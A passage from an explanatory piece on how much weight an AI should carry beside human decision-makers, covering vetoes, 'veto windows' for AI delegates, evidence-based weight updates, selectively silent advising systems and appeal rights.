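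The AI can block the operation but can't force it through. Higher stakes have thus given the AI a veto, though its weight is still 34 percent. Patients might dislike this rule if they see it as letting a machine overrule five doctors, or welcome it as an extra safety check. Surveys that ask only for a percentage can't distinguish an AI that may stop a decision from one that may impose it.

Whether people can undo a decision matters too. If an AI assigns a shift badly, a manager can change it the next day, so the AI could act first and let people object. Zhu and colleagues suggest "veto windows" for AI delegates, which would give people time to stop an agent's action. That might keep more of the benefit of delegation than asking people to approve every move, since participants often changed or ignored the AI's good suggestions. But a veto window is useless if nobody is watching, and it can't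 prevent harm that happens before people can respond.

A rule could also raise or lower the AI's weight as results come in. This follows from the formula for optimal weights, but adjusting the weight reliably takes a lot of evidence. If the AI gets 45 of its first 50 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. Its best share beside five humans who are each right 70 percent of the time could then be from about 24 to 42 percent. A hiring committee would need even longer to gather enough evidence, because it has no results for the candidates it rejected. Updating the AI can also make its old results a poor guide to its new ones.

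The AI could also speak only when its advice is likely to help. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) presents a system that estimates how likely a particular person is to accept its advice. It also accounts for the time and effort people spend dealing with advice that contradicts their own judgement, and stays silent when the expected benefit is too small. In tests on several datasets, it did better than comparable systems that did not account for people's behaviour, but the people in those tests were simulated, so it still needs testing with real ones. A system that stays silent when it expects a person to reject its advice could also leave some of that person's worst mistakes unchallenged.

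Conditional rules are easier to abuse than a fixed limit. A manager who wants to save time could classify a dismissal as routine, or report only the cases the AI got right. An organisation could reduce that risk by having someone outside the department set the categories and check the results.

It could also give everyone affected a right to appeal, which mattered far more to people in the permit experiment than the human share did. An appeal would be a better check if the person hearing it judged the case before seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise the same AI could influence both the original decision and the review.
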